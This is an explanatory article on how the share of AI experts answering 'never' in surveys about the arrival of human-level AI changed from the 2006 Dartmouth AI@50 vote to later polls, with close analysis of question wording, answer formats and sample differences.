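# The declining share of AI experts who say human-level AI will never arrive, 2006 to 2025

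## What it means when an expert answers "never"

Human-level AI is a loose name for artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Pollsters have been asking specialists for its arrival date since 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, included 20 of these polls by early 2024. Most of the polls produce dates, and some also let respondents answer "never".

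In July 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. The organizers asked participants for the earliest year by which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41 percent of those who voted answered "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) later published the tally in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In polls of AI researchers since AI@50, about 1 to 25 percent have answered "never", depending on the question.

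The share of experts answering "never" could have fallen because later pollsters described a different event, offered different answers, or asked different people, or because researchers changed their minds. We would learn something new about what experts believe only if they had changed their minds.

### Impossible, unbuilt or very late

An expert who answers "never" may mean that no machine could do it, even in principle. Or the expert may think that a machine could, but that nobody will ever build one because of the cost, a ban or a catastrophe that ends the research first. Or the expert may expect it so far in the future that a date isn't worth naming. In a survey on a related subject, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median answers were a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible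 in principle, 73 percent that someone will eventually create them, and 65 percent that this happens by 2100. Subtracting medians is imprecise, but it gives roughly a 10 percent chance that such systems are impossible, 17 percent that they are possible but never built, and 8 percent that they are built after 2100. Very late and never are the easiest of these answers to confuse. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled AI researchers about superintelligence in 2016, one wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never" (quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*). Someone else with the same expectation could easily have answered "never".

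Pollsters can rule out some of these meanings. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which excluded catastrophe, and let them pick any year up to 5000, so that a respondent who expected a wait of centuries could say so. The voters at Dartmouth got neither the instruction nor the wide range of years, so their "never" could have had any of the three meanings.

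### A count of people and a degree of belief

A "never" share is the percentage of respondents who choose or write "never". It is easy to confuse with a probability of never, which is also a percentage but measures how likely one respondent thinks it is that human-level AI will never arrive.

In Etzioni's poll, for example, a quarter of respondents chose "never" for superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected to Etzioni's sceptical interpretation of his results. They wrote that the same figures would have supported a headline announcing that three quarters of experts regard superintelligent AI as inevitable. This is a fair criticism of Etzioni, but the headline would go too far in the other direction. A researcher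 who saw a 40 percent chance that superintelligence would never come could reasonably have chosen one of the dated answers without believing that it was inevitable.

Some surveys ask experts how likely "never" is instead of counting how many choose it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 and asked how likely it was that AI systems would never have subjective experience. This is a different event from human-level AI, so the percentages can't be applied to it. The median was 10 percent and the mean 28.67 percent. Since at least half of the researchers gave 10 percent or less, the other half must have averaged 47 percent or more. A sizeable group therefore had serious doubts despite the low median, but neither figure shows how many would have ticked a box marked "never".

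A probability of arrival by a given date also differs from an answer of "never". In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, included a question about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The other 20 percent includes arrival after 2100 and arrival before 2100 that leaves at least half of the panel unconvinced, so it is not the probability of "never".

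### Two ways to ask for a date

A respondent with settled views assigns each future year *t* a probability, *F(t)*, that human-level AI will have arrived by then. *F* can rise or stay flat over time but cannot fall. If the respondent thinks human-level AI may never arrive, *F* levels off below 100 percent, and the gap between that ceiling and 100 percent is the respondent's probability of "never."

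Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe two ways to elicit such a curve. A fixed-probabilities question gives the respondent a chance, usually 10, 50 or 90 percent, and asks for the year by which the curve reaches it. A fixed-years question gives periods, such as 10, 20 or 40 years, and asks for the chances. Grace and colleagues used both in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the fixed-probabilities half of the design reads "How many years until you expect" a 10, 50 or 90 percent probability of HLMI existing, and the fixed-years half reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years.

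"Never" means very different things in the two types of question. In a fixed-probabilities question, it should mean that the respondent's probability of human-level AI ever arriving is lower than the level the pollster named. A consistent respondent therefore answers "never" at the 10 percent level only if they think the probability that it never arrives is above 90 percent. The threshold falls to 50 percent at the 50 percent level, and to just 10 percent at the 90 percent level. A researcher who is 85 percent sure that human-level AI is coming therefore has to answer "never" at the 90 percent level, because they don't think the probability will ever reach 90 percent.

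Experts can't answer "never" to a fixed-years question. Suppose an expert puts the chance of human-level AI at 5, 10 and 20 percent within the next 10, 20 and 40 years. Those three answers don't show whether the expert thinks the chance will level off at 30 percent or rise slowly to 100 percent over three centuries.

### Ten researchers

In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, two give a 30 percent chance that human-level AI ever arrives, three give 70 percent and five give 95 percent. A pollster asks each for the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent, and accepts "never" as an answer.

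| Researchers | Chance it ever arrives | Probability of never | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 70% | a year | never | never |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | a year | a year | never |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | a year | a year | a year |
| All ten | | 25.5% on average | 0% say never | 20% say never | 50% say never |

The average probability of never is (2 × 70 + 3 × 30 + 5 × 5) / 10, or 25.5 percent, which matches none of the three shares. Depending on which share they used, a journalist could report that none, a fifth or half of the ten experts think human-level AI will never come, even though the experts' beliefs are the same in each case.

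The Dartmouth voters chose among four boxes with dates and one marked "never", without giving probabilities. AI Impacts cautions that it is unclear how people interpret a question that simply asks when something will happen, and suggests that they may give the point where the chance reaches 50 percent. If so, two of the ten researchers answer "never". But voters might instead tick the box they think is most likely. Suppose the three researchers in the middle spread their 70 percent over the four dated boxes as 10, 20, 20 and 20. Their 30 percent on "never" is then higher than their figure for any dated box, so they tick "never", and the share rises from 20 to 50 percent without anyone becoming more doubtful.

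The shares of experts who answer "never" at several probability levels give some information about the average probability they assign to never. By HLMI, Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could do most professions no worse than a typical person does. They put a "never" box beside each level, and 1.2, 4.1 and 16.5 percent of their respondents ticked it at 10, 50 and 90 percent. Each pattern of ticks limits a consistent respondent's probability of never to a range. The average is about 4 percent if everyone is at the bottom of their range and 18 percent if everyone is at the top. That is a wide range, but it is considerably more informative than the 16.5 percent figure alone.

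Respondents don't quite read their answers off a steady curve in their heads, as all of this supposes, because the form of the question also affects what they say. They answer the two question types differently, even though the two are logically equivalent, as Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017. In the 2023 ESPAI, which used essentially the same definition of HLMI as in 2016, the 50 percent point was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied chances, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). If the form of the question can double the wait, it can presumably also decide whether a wavering respondent answers "never". The thresholds above are best taken as what an answer should mean, and real answers will scatter around them.

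The published curves also don't show how likely respondents thought it was that human-level AI would never arrive. The ESPAI team fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averages the results. Every cumulative gamma curve approaches 100 percent over time, so it can represent a permanent chance of "never" only as an extremely late date. In 2023, some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the form required a number of years, and the team entered 100,000,000 years for them. This is a reasonable way to calculate a median date, and the team found that the exact size of the number made no difference to its analysis.

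### When a falling share is evidence

A fall in the "never" share shows that researchers changed their beliefs only if the question, the answer options and the group invited to respond all stayed the same. If any of these changed, the fall may come from the polling. Among the ten researchers, the "never" share went from 50 percent to zero when the pollster changed only the level of AI named in the question.

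This standard is hard to meet, even for researchers who try. Müller and Bostrom chose questions similar to those in earlier polls so that readers could compare the answers over time. But the machine they described, which handles most professions as well as a typical human, is a long way from one that simulates every aspect of human intelligence. Keeping the pool fixed is harder still, because only some of the people invited reply. In the 2023 ESPAI, 15 percent did, and two rounds with identical invitation lists could still draw replies from rather different researchers. The way around this is to survey the same individuals again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports such a survey for HLMI, which in 2019 put the question to people who had already answered it in 2016.

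Even with all three fixed, the size of a fall is a poor guide to how far beliefs moved, because the share changes only when someone crosses the threshold. Suppose the two most doubtful of the ten researchers raise their estimated chance of arrival from 30 to 45 percent. The average probability of "never" drops by three points, to 22.5 percent, but none of the three shares changes. If instead the five most confident researchers lower their estimates from 95 to 89 percent, the average rises by the same three points, to 28.5 percent, and the "never" share at the 90 percent level jumps from half of the researchers to all of them.

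## The 2006 Dartmouth poll and its 41 percent

The 41 percent comes from one multiple-choice question that the organizers of AI@50 asked their audience on July 13, 2006, the first day of the three-day conference. James Moor, a Dartmouth philosophy professor, directed the event. *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006), an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, reports over 40 presentations, most of them about the future of the field. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, contributed $200,000.

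The audience used wireless handsets to vote on 12 questions the first day, 17 the second and 10 the third. Moor left the results out of his published report on the conference. Müller and Bostrom later got them from Moor and his fellow organizer Carey Heckman, and printed three of the 39 questions, all from the first day.

### The votes

The 41 percent comes from a question about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The other two questions were about when people would understand the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. One was about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organized, and the other was about its basic operations, or mental steps.

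| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of intelligence | People understand the brain's architecture | People understand the brain's basic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 12 (11%) | 16 (18%) |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 (2%) | 15 (14%) | 9 (10%) |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 (11%) | 24 (22%) | 19 (21%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 44 (40%) | 26 (29%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 15 (14%) | 19 (21%) |
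| Votes | 123 | 110 | 89 |

The question about basic operations had slightly different answer options. The 16 votes in its top row include 5 for "today", and the 26 votes in its fourth row were for "within the next 100 years or more".

On the question about machines, "never" tied with "more than 50 years", and only 23 of the 123 voters expected success within half a century. If the voters had been a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error on the 41 percent would be 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 123), or about 9 percentage points, giving a 95 percent interval of roughly 32 to 49 percent. The highest "never" share in later polls of AI researchers is about 25 percent, which is below that interval, so the small number of votes can't explain the difference. But the voters were whoever came to an anniversary conference, and the interval doesn't account for that.

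AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) has the same two figures of 41 percent, but lists the number of voters as unknown and describes a poll of seven questions. It gives the question as when computers will be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", while the organizers had asked for the earliest date. Some people asked for the earliest date will give the soonest one they can imagine instead of the one they expect, so a "never" in reply to the organizers' wording is, if anything, the stronger statement.

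### Who voted

Müller, who spoke at the conference, and Bostrom describe an audience of prominent AI researchers, young researchers DARPA had paid to attend, and a few theoreticians. All the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop also came: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Trenchard More, Oliver Selfridge and Ray Solomonoff. They disagreed about what AI would be like in 2056. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by then but not assured. Selfridge thought computers would still fall short of it, while Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. More came closest to "never", suggesting that machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination. Müller and Bostrom give only totals, so we can't tell how any of the five voted.

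Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubts that the voters were mostly experts. According to AI Impacts, he thinks many of them were probably college students. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), he also complains that attendance at AI@50 is not an objective way to select experts. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book on superintelligence, likewise guesses that many of the participants were not AI experts.

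The conference programme allows a partial check. It lists 32 speakers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, and eight people who had submitted papers, several of them philosophers (Dartmouth College, 2006). DARPA had paid for 25 "young post docs", who already held doctorates and would count as experts by most standards. Another 17 people, not listed as speakers, directed the conference or sat on its committees. That makes 82 people with a known connection to the event.

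If all 82 voted on the first day, the programme doesn't account for the other 41 voters, a third of the total. They may have been college students, Dartmouth staff, or researchers who came to listen. There would be more of them if some of the 82 missed the vote, and fewer if DARPA paid for more than 25 young researchers, as the organizers later suggested by speaking of several dozen. So Muehlhauser could well be right that many voters were students, but it is unlikely that most were.

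The unlisted voters could have made a big difference to the result. If all 41 of them voted "never", only 9 of the 82 people listed on the programme did, or 11 percent. If none of them did, the share among the listed people was 61 percent. If the listed people's share was 25 percent, in line with the highest later figure, about 30 of the 41 unlisted voters must have chosen "never", which would make them nearly three times as likely to choose it as the listed people. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and students could just as easily have been more hopeful than their professors. Muehlhauser's objection is a good reason not to treat the 41 percent as a measurement of expert opinion, but it doesn't show that the true figure was lower.

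### The same audience on the brain

The audience's other answers are better evidence of what "never" meant to them. On the same day, they chose from the same five answers to say when people would understand the brain's architecture, and only 14 percent chose "never". About 46 percent expected this within 50 years, while 19 percent expected machines to simulate every aspect of intelligence in that time.

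Thirteen fewer people voted on the architecture than on machines. Even if all 13 were sceptics who would have answered "never", the share would have risen only to 28 out of 123, or 23 percent. If everyone who voted on the architecture also voted on machines, at least 22 people (50 − 15 − 13) answered "never" about machines but gave a date for understanding the architecture.

The comparison with basic operations is weaker because 34 voters are missing. If all of them had said "never", the share would have been 53 out of 123, or 43 percent, which is more than enough to close the gap. The two shares would match if 31 of the 34 had said "never", but only about one in five of the people who did vote on basic operations chose that answer. Missing voters are therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the gap.

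Those 22 or more people expected someone to understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, yet they also held that machines would never fully simulate human intelligence. The two answers are compatible if a simulation requires more than understanding the architecture, if people gain the knowledge but never build the machine, or if human intelligence includes something besides thought. Some voters, who had a few seconds to answer on a handset, may not have noticed the apparent contradiction.

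### "Every aspect"

The organizers took their wording from the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Dartmouth College printed this conjecture in the programme, so the audience was in effect voting on when the field's founding claim would come true.

The word "every" makes that claim very demanding. Someone who expects machines to do science, run companies and write good novels, but never to have a sense of humor, should answer "never" if they regard humor as an aspect of intelligence. The same goes for emotion and consciousness. According to AI Impacts, Muehlhauser suggested that voters may have understood the question as partly about whether machines could be conscious.

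People at the conference did talk about intelligence in this way. Minsky's talk was called "The Emotion Machine". Brock Brower, a member of the steering committee, spoke to Danny Bradbury (2006) for *It's a no-brainer*, a newspaper article about the anniversary. Brower said that by the age of 75 people start to count emotion as a form of intelligence. He also dismissed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an idiot savant without a mental state. Bradbury explained that by human-level AI McCarthy meant machines that really have a mind.

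But that explanation was in Bradbury's words. McCarthy said people would recognize human-level AI by its performance, because it would be able to answer questions about the consequences of personal or national policies. A machine could do that without feeling anything. The word "simulate" also counts against the consciousness reading, because a machine might simulate grief without grieving. A voter who took the word literally could answer without deciding whether machines can have experiences.

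The votes on the brain fit Muehlhauser's suggestion, since "never" was less common when the question mentioned only "human thought". They fit other explanations equally well. For example, voters may have been more confident in neuroscience than in engineering, since the brain questions were about what people will understand. Unlike later surveys about machine experience, none of the three published questions separates consciousness from ability, so the vote can't show how many of the 50 had consciousness in mind. It does show that voters could answer "never" about every aspect of intelligence and still be quite optimistic about simulating thought.

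### Before 2006

AI@50 seems to be the earliest poll with a recorded "never" share. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* includes only two earlier polls, Donald Michie's and a 2005 survey by Bainbridge of 26 people in technology. The median date for human-level AI in Bainbridge's survey was 2085, and no "never" share is listed for it.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show "intelligence at adult human level". Michie published the answers as a graph and said almost nothing about how the poll worked. Müller and Bostrom read five points off the graph: 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50 years.

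They printed these numbers as percentages, but the numbers add up to only 62. They make more sense as counts of people, with five of the 67 giving no answer. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the number of respondents at 63, one more than that total, and took the median answer to be 50 years, which also works only if the numbers are counts. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* similarly describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

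Michie mentioned no "never" option, and there appear to have been only five answers to choose from. A computer scientist who thought machines would never reach adult human intelligence would probably have chosen "more than 50 years", as 25 of the 67 respondents did, or skipped the question, as five did. The share who believed "never" could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 45 percent (30 of 67). The same respondents also rated the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, and about half of those who replied called it substantial or overwhelming. They presumably thought such machines were possible.

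Published predictions don't provide an earlier baseline either. *AI timeline predictions*, an online analysis of forecasts, reports an impression that people had recently become a little less likely to call AI impossible and more likely to say that it would take a century or two. But it gives no percentage for this, and the impression concerns only people who chose to publish predictions.

Combining "never" with "more than 50 years" allows a more direct comparison of the 1972 and 2006 polls. In 1972, 25 of the 62 people in Michie's graph (40 percent) gave the longest answer. At Dartmouth, 100 of 123 (81 percent) gave one of the two longest answers. Some of this difference must come from the wording, because the 1972 poll asked about adult human intelligence, which is an easier target than the "every aspect" of human intelligence in the 2006 poll. But Muehlhauser, who reviewed decades of predictions,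 found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because the field's early optimism had failed. If the Dartmouth voters were cautious for the same reason, the 41 percent may reflect an unusually pessimistic period, and some of the later decline in "never" answers could be a return to the confidence of 1972.

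## "Never" answers in surveys from 2009 to 2026

Since the Dartmouth vote, experts have answered at least 15 surveys about the arrival of human-level AI or something close to it. The first few were small polls at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) or its effects. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) is based on 35 forms collected at the Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills) summarizes the answers that 60 people gave by email after the 2011 AGI conference.

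Later pollsters mostly approached mainstream AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) surveyed 301 experts in AI and robotics, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed 164 people from three conferences. The largest surveys are the three rounds of ESPAI. AIMultiple, a website that compiles AI forecasts, lists a smaller survey from 2019.

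The table lists all 15 in date order, below the Dartmouth vote. Where a survey covered several probability levels or machines, the shares are in the same order as the levels or machines.

| Survey | Respondents | Event asked about | Way to answer "never" | "Never" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | One of five answers | 41% |
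| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Superhuman AI, the last of four milestones | As a best guess | About 43%, second-hand |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | A machine can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | Written in at 10, 50 and 90% | 6%, 6% and 14% |
| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 | AGI, as each respondent defined it | One of five answers | Little over 10% at most |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Not offered | Not reported |
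| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical human | A box at 10, 50 and 90% | 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | One of four answers | 25% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not offered | Not reported |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | One of eight answers at 10, 50 and 90% | Not reported |
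| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 | AI can do 99, 90 or 50% of paid human tasks | Not offered; over 5,000 years counted as "never" | 9%, 4–5% and 3% |
| Prague conference poll, 2018 | Not reported | Human-level AI | Not reported | 2% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human | Not offered | Not reported |
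| Survey listed by AIMultiple, 2019 | Unclear, at least 29 | AGI | Unclear | 21% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | Same as ESPAI 2016 | Not offered | Not reported; at most 10% of those charted |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | Same as ESPAI 2016 | Not offered, but some typed it in | Not reported |
| LEAP, 2026 | Panel of experts and skilled forecasters | AGI before 2100 | Not offered | Not reported |

### No steady decline

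The share of experts who answered "never" rose and fell between surveys rather than declining steadily from 41 percent. In the surveys that seem to have taken a single answer from each expert, it was at most a little over 10 percent in 2011, 25 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2018 and 21 percent in 2019. It is much more likely that the pollsters asked different kinds of people about different machines than that experts changed their minds so sharply. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, for example, while the 2 percent comes from a conference for people who want to build human-level AI.

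The surveys that asked about probability levels had more consistent results. At the 90 percent level, 14 percent answered "never" in 2011 and 16.5 percent in 2012 and 2013. The nearest equivalent in 2018 is the 9 percent who answered "never" for AI that can do 99 percent of paid tasks. The drop of about 7 points from 2012 and 2013 to 2018 is roughly the size of the margin of error on the difference, and the two surveys described different machines. At the 50 percent level, the shares were 6 percent in 2011, 4 percent in 2012 and 2013, and at most about 10 percent in 2022.

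Nearly all of the fall therefore came between the Dartmouth vote and the polls of 2011 to 2013. The boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, began in 2012, too late to explain why the shares at Winter Intelligence and AGI-11 were so far below 41 percent. The small number of respondents doesn't explain it either. If each of the 35 Winter Intelligence respondents had been 41 percent likely to answer "never", the chance of five or fewer doing so would have been less than one in a thousand.

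But as far as anyone knows, none of those 35 people had been at Dartmouth, and the form described a different machine, so the fall doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

The "never" share is also unknown for most of the responses. The later surveys whose size is known received about 5,000 responses, but only about 500 of these came from surveys with a known "never" share. The other 4,500 include nearly all the responses from machine learning researchers in the series, whose opinions most readers would want to know.

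### Three polls of people interested in AGI

At AGI-09, Baum and colleagues asked when AI would reach each of four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. Seventeen of the 21 participants were doing AI research. For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent confident that AI would reach it, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

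The "never" count for the AGI-09 survey comes from a blogger's reading of a chart. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) charted the respondents' best guesses for a magazine, and a blog post with the same title described the chart. The blogger counted nine people (43 percent) who said AI would never become superhuman and eleven who expected it to by the 2040s, which would leave only one in between. If the count is right, the "never" share was higher than the roughly 1 to 25 percent in later polls, but the question was about AI well beyond human level. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points.

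The count may be wrong. The blogger wrote that respondents agreed most on "never", with nine answers, and next most on Nobel-quality science in the 2020s, which a third of them expected. But another blog post about the same chart, by one of the survey's participants, reported that 42 percent expected AI to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years and 38 percent expected it to match a third-grader. Those shares are nine and eight of the 21 respondents, both more than a third, so at least one of the bloggers must have misread the chart.

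The first blogger gave no "never" count for the easier milestones, but reported that 15 of the 21 respondents expected AI to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, so at most six (29 percent) can have answered "never" for that milestone. The respondents may not all have had the same test in mind. When some asked, the interviewers encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation instead of a five-minute one, which a simple chatbot might pass by trickery.

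Goertzel and colleagues also report that every respondent, including those who answered "never" about superhuman AI, gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades.

The blogger who had taken part in the survey thought it would probably be easier to build an AI capable of powerful and creative thinking than one that imitates a human mind. To pass as human, an AI would have to fake getting bored, wandering off from a task and caring about sexual attraction, and the blogger saw no compelling reason to spend money on developing that ability. By the same reasoning, someone could have voted "never" at Dartmouth because they thought nobody would bother to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, while still expecting machines to win Nobel prizes.

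The more carefully worded Winter Intelligence form defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and wrote in the years by which the chance of such intelligence would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Its instructions included an explicit invitation to answer "never", which made it easier to express doubt than in most surveys.

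Two of the 35 gave answers implying that such a machine was impossible, and another three gave answers implying that the chance of ever building one was between 50 and 90 percent. Two people (6 percent) therefore answered "never" at the 10 and 50 percent levels, and five (14 percent) at the 90 percent level. If the other 30 were consistent, each thought the chance of "never" was 10 percent or less. The average probability of "never" was then at least (2 × 100 + 3 × 10) / 35, or about 7 percent, and at most (2 × 100 + 3 × 50 + 30 × 10) / 35, or about 19 percent. Müller and Bostrom's figures give nearly the same range, 4 to 18 percent.

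Sandberg and Bostrom described their poll as an informal survey of an already self-selected group. About 41 percent of conference attendees returned the form. Only eight respondents worked mainly in AI and robotics, with another eight in computer science and engineering and six in philosophy. Views varied little by field, but a sample this small could have revealed only very large differences.

James Barrat, a writer on AI, and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had also worked on the AGI-09 survey, ran an even simpler poll at AGI-11. They asked when AGI would be effectively implemented and offered five choices: before 2030, 2030 to 2049, 2050 to 2099, after 2100, and never. Of the more than 200 people registered for the conference, 60 replied.

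Mills reports that nearly 90 percent of the 60 respondents expected AGI before 2100, which leaves six or seven who answered "after 2100" or "never". The share sometimes quoted for "never" is 2 percent, which would be one person. These totals are consistent with that figure, but also with any other share up to a little over 10 percent.

The question also let respondents use their own definition of AGI ("however I define it"). A doubter could therefore give a date by choosing an easier definition, while someone who considered consciousness essential could answer "never". Many respondents commented that the survey should have offered more or different options.

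### Larger surveys, fewer counts

Walsh suspected that people who attend AGI conferences expect human-level AI unusually soon. In January and February 2017, he surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 roboticists, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. For each of the three probability levels, respondents chose one of six years from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" or "never".

Walsh's survey could have been the best follow-up to Müller and Bostrom's, because he used the same kind of machine and the same probability levels with a larger group of mainstream researchers. But he published the results as medians and cumulative curves, without saying how many people chose "never". The AI experts' median date was 2061 for a 50 percent chance and 2109 for a 90 percent chance. So more than half of them answered "after 2100" or "never" at the 90 percent level, but the share that chose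 "never" could be anything from zero to half.

The date of 2109 is a little odd, because 2100 was the last year on the form. Walsh calculated medians by interpolating between the two nearest dates, so he must have treated "after 2100" as a specific year. One number from the original data would be more useful here than any of these calculations.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did report a count of "never" answers, although they had not offered "never" as an option. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly selected attendees of two mainstream conferences in Stockholm and a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete surveys, a completion rate of 40 percent. The survey asked when AI would be able to do a given percentage of the tasks that people are paid to do at least as well as a typical human, without naming human-level AI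 or AGI.

The question had five versions. In three, many separate AI systems could together do 50, 90 or 99 percent of the tasks. In the other two, a single broadly capable system could do 90 or 99 percent. For each version, respondents wrote the number of years until the chance that such AI would exist reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The researchers treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never".

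| AI can do | "Never", many separate systems | "Never", one broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of paid tasks | 5 (3%) | Not asked |
| 90% of paid tasks | 6 (4%) | 8 (5%) |
| 99% of paid tasks | 15 (9%) | 15 (9%) |

The 15 people in the bottom row include everyone who answered "never" to any version of the question. Ten of them therefore thought AI would eventually do half of all paid tasks but answered "never" for 99 percent. Answers differed little depending on whether one system or many did the work. The number of "never" answers jumps between the 90 and 99 percent versions, which suggests that most of these doubters had in mind a small group of tasks that AI would never manage.

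The cut-off at 5,000 years is arbitrary, but some respondents confirmed in the comments that their extreme answers meant "never" or "not possible". The rule can still misclassify people. One Winter Intelligence respondent gave the year 10,000 for a 90 percent chance, which would have counted as a sixth "never" under this rule. The rule could also miss some "never" answers. Another seven people in the 2018 survey left blanks or gave dates in the wrong order for at least one version. If all seven meant "never", the share for 99 percent of tasks would rise from 9 to 13 percent.

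A person also needed only one extreme answer to be among the 15. Someone who put the 50 percent point within a century but the 90 percent point 6,000 years away would count. The 9 percent should therefore be compared with answers at the 90 percent level in other surveys, not with the Dartmouth vote.

The AI companies GoodAI and SingularityNET ran their own poll at the Prague conference. Of the respondents, 37 percent expected human-level AI within 10 years, 28 percent thought it would take 20 years, and 2 percent thought it would never exist, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). The remaining third must have given a later date or no clear answer. Most responses came with caveats.

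The 2 percent figure is one of the lowest in the series, but it is hard to interpret without the number of respondents or a definition of human-level AI. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) describes the same poll as one about AGI. The World Economic Forum's article says some people equate human-level AI with AGI, while others consider it the last step before AGI. Both companies behind the poll also had an interest in AGI appearing close.

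The 21 percent who answered "never" in 2019 are a reason not to rely on the Prague figure from the year before. In the 2019 survey, which AIMultiple lists, 45 percent expected AGI before 2060, 34 percent expected it after 2060, and 21 percent said never. These rounded percentages require at least 29 respondents, and in a group of 29, six would have answered "never" and the margin of error would be about 15 points. The result doesn't show that doubts had returned by 2019, only that small polls taken a year apart could give very different impressions.

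*Forecasting AI Progress* covers a much larger survey from the same year, which Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent to all 2,652 authors at two leading machine learning conferences of 2018. Respondents, except those who had already answered in 2016, forecast when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. They were to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service, which removed one reason for answering "never". The 90 percent threshold removed another, because a respondent could regard a few tasks as impossible and still give a date.

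The survey used both fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, and neither offered "never" as an answer. Zhang and colleagues did not publish a count of people who wrote in "never" or gave an absurdly large number. They acknowledged that their fitted curves, like those of ESPAI, cannot represent the belief that human-level AI will never arrive.

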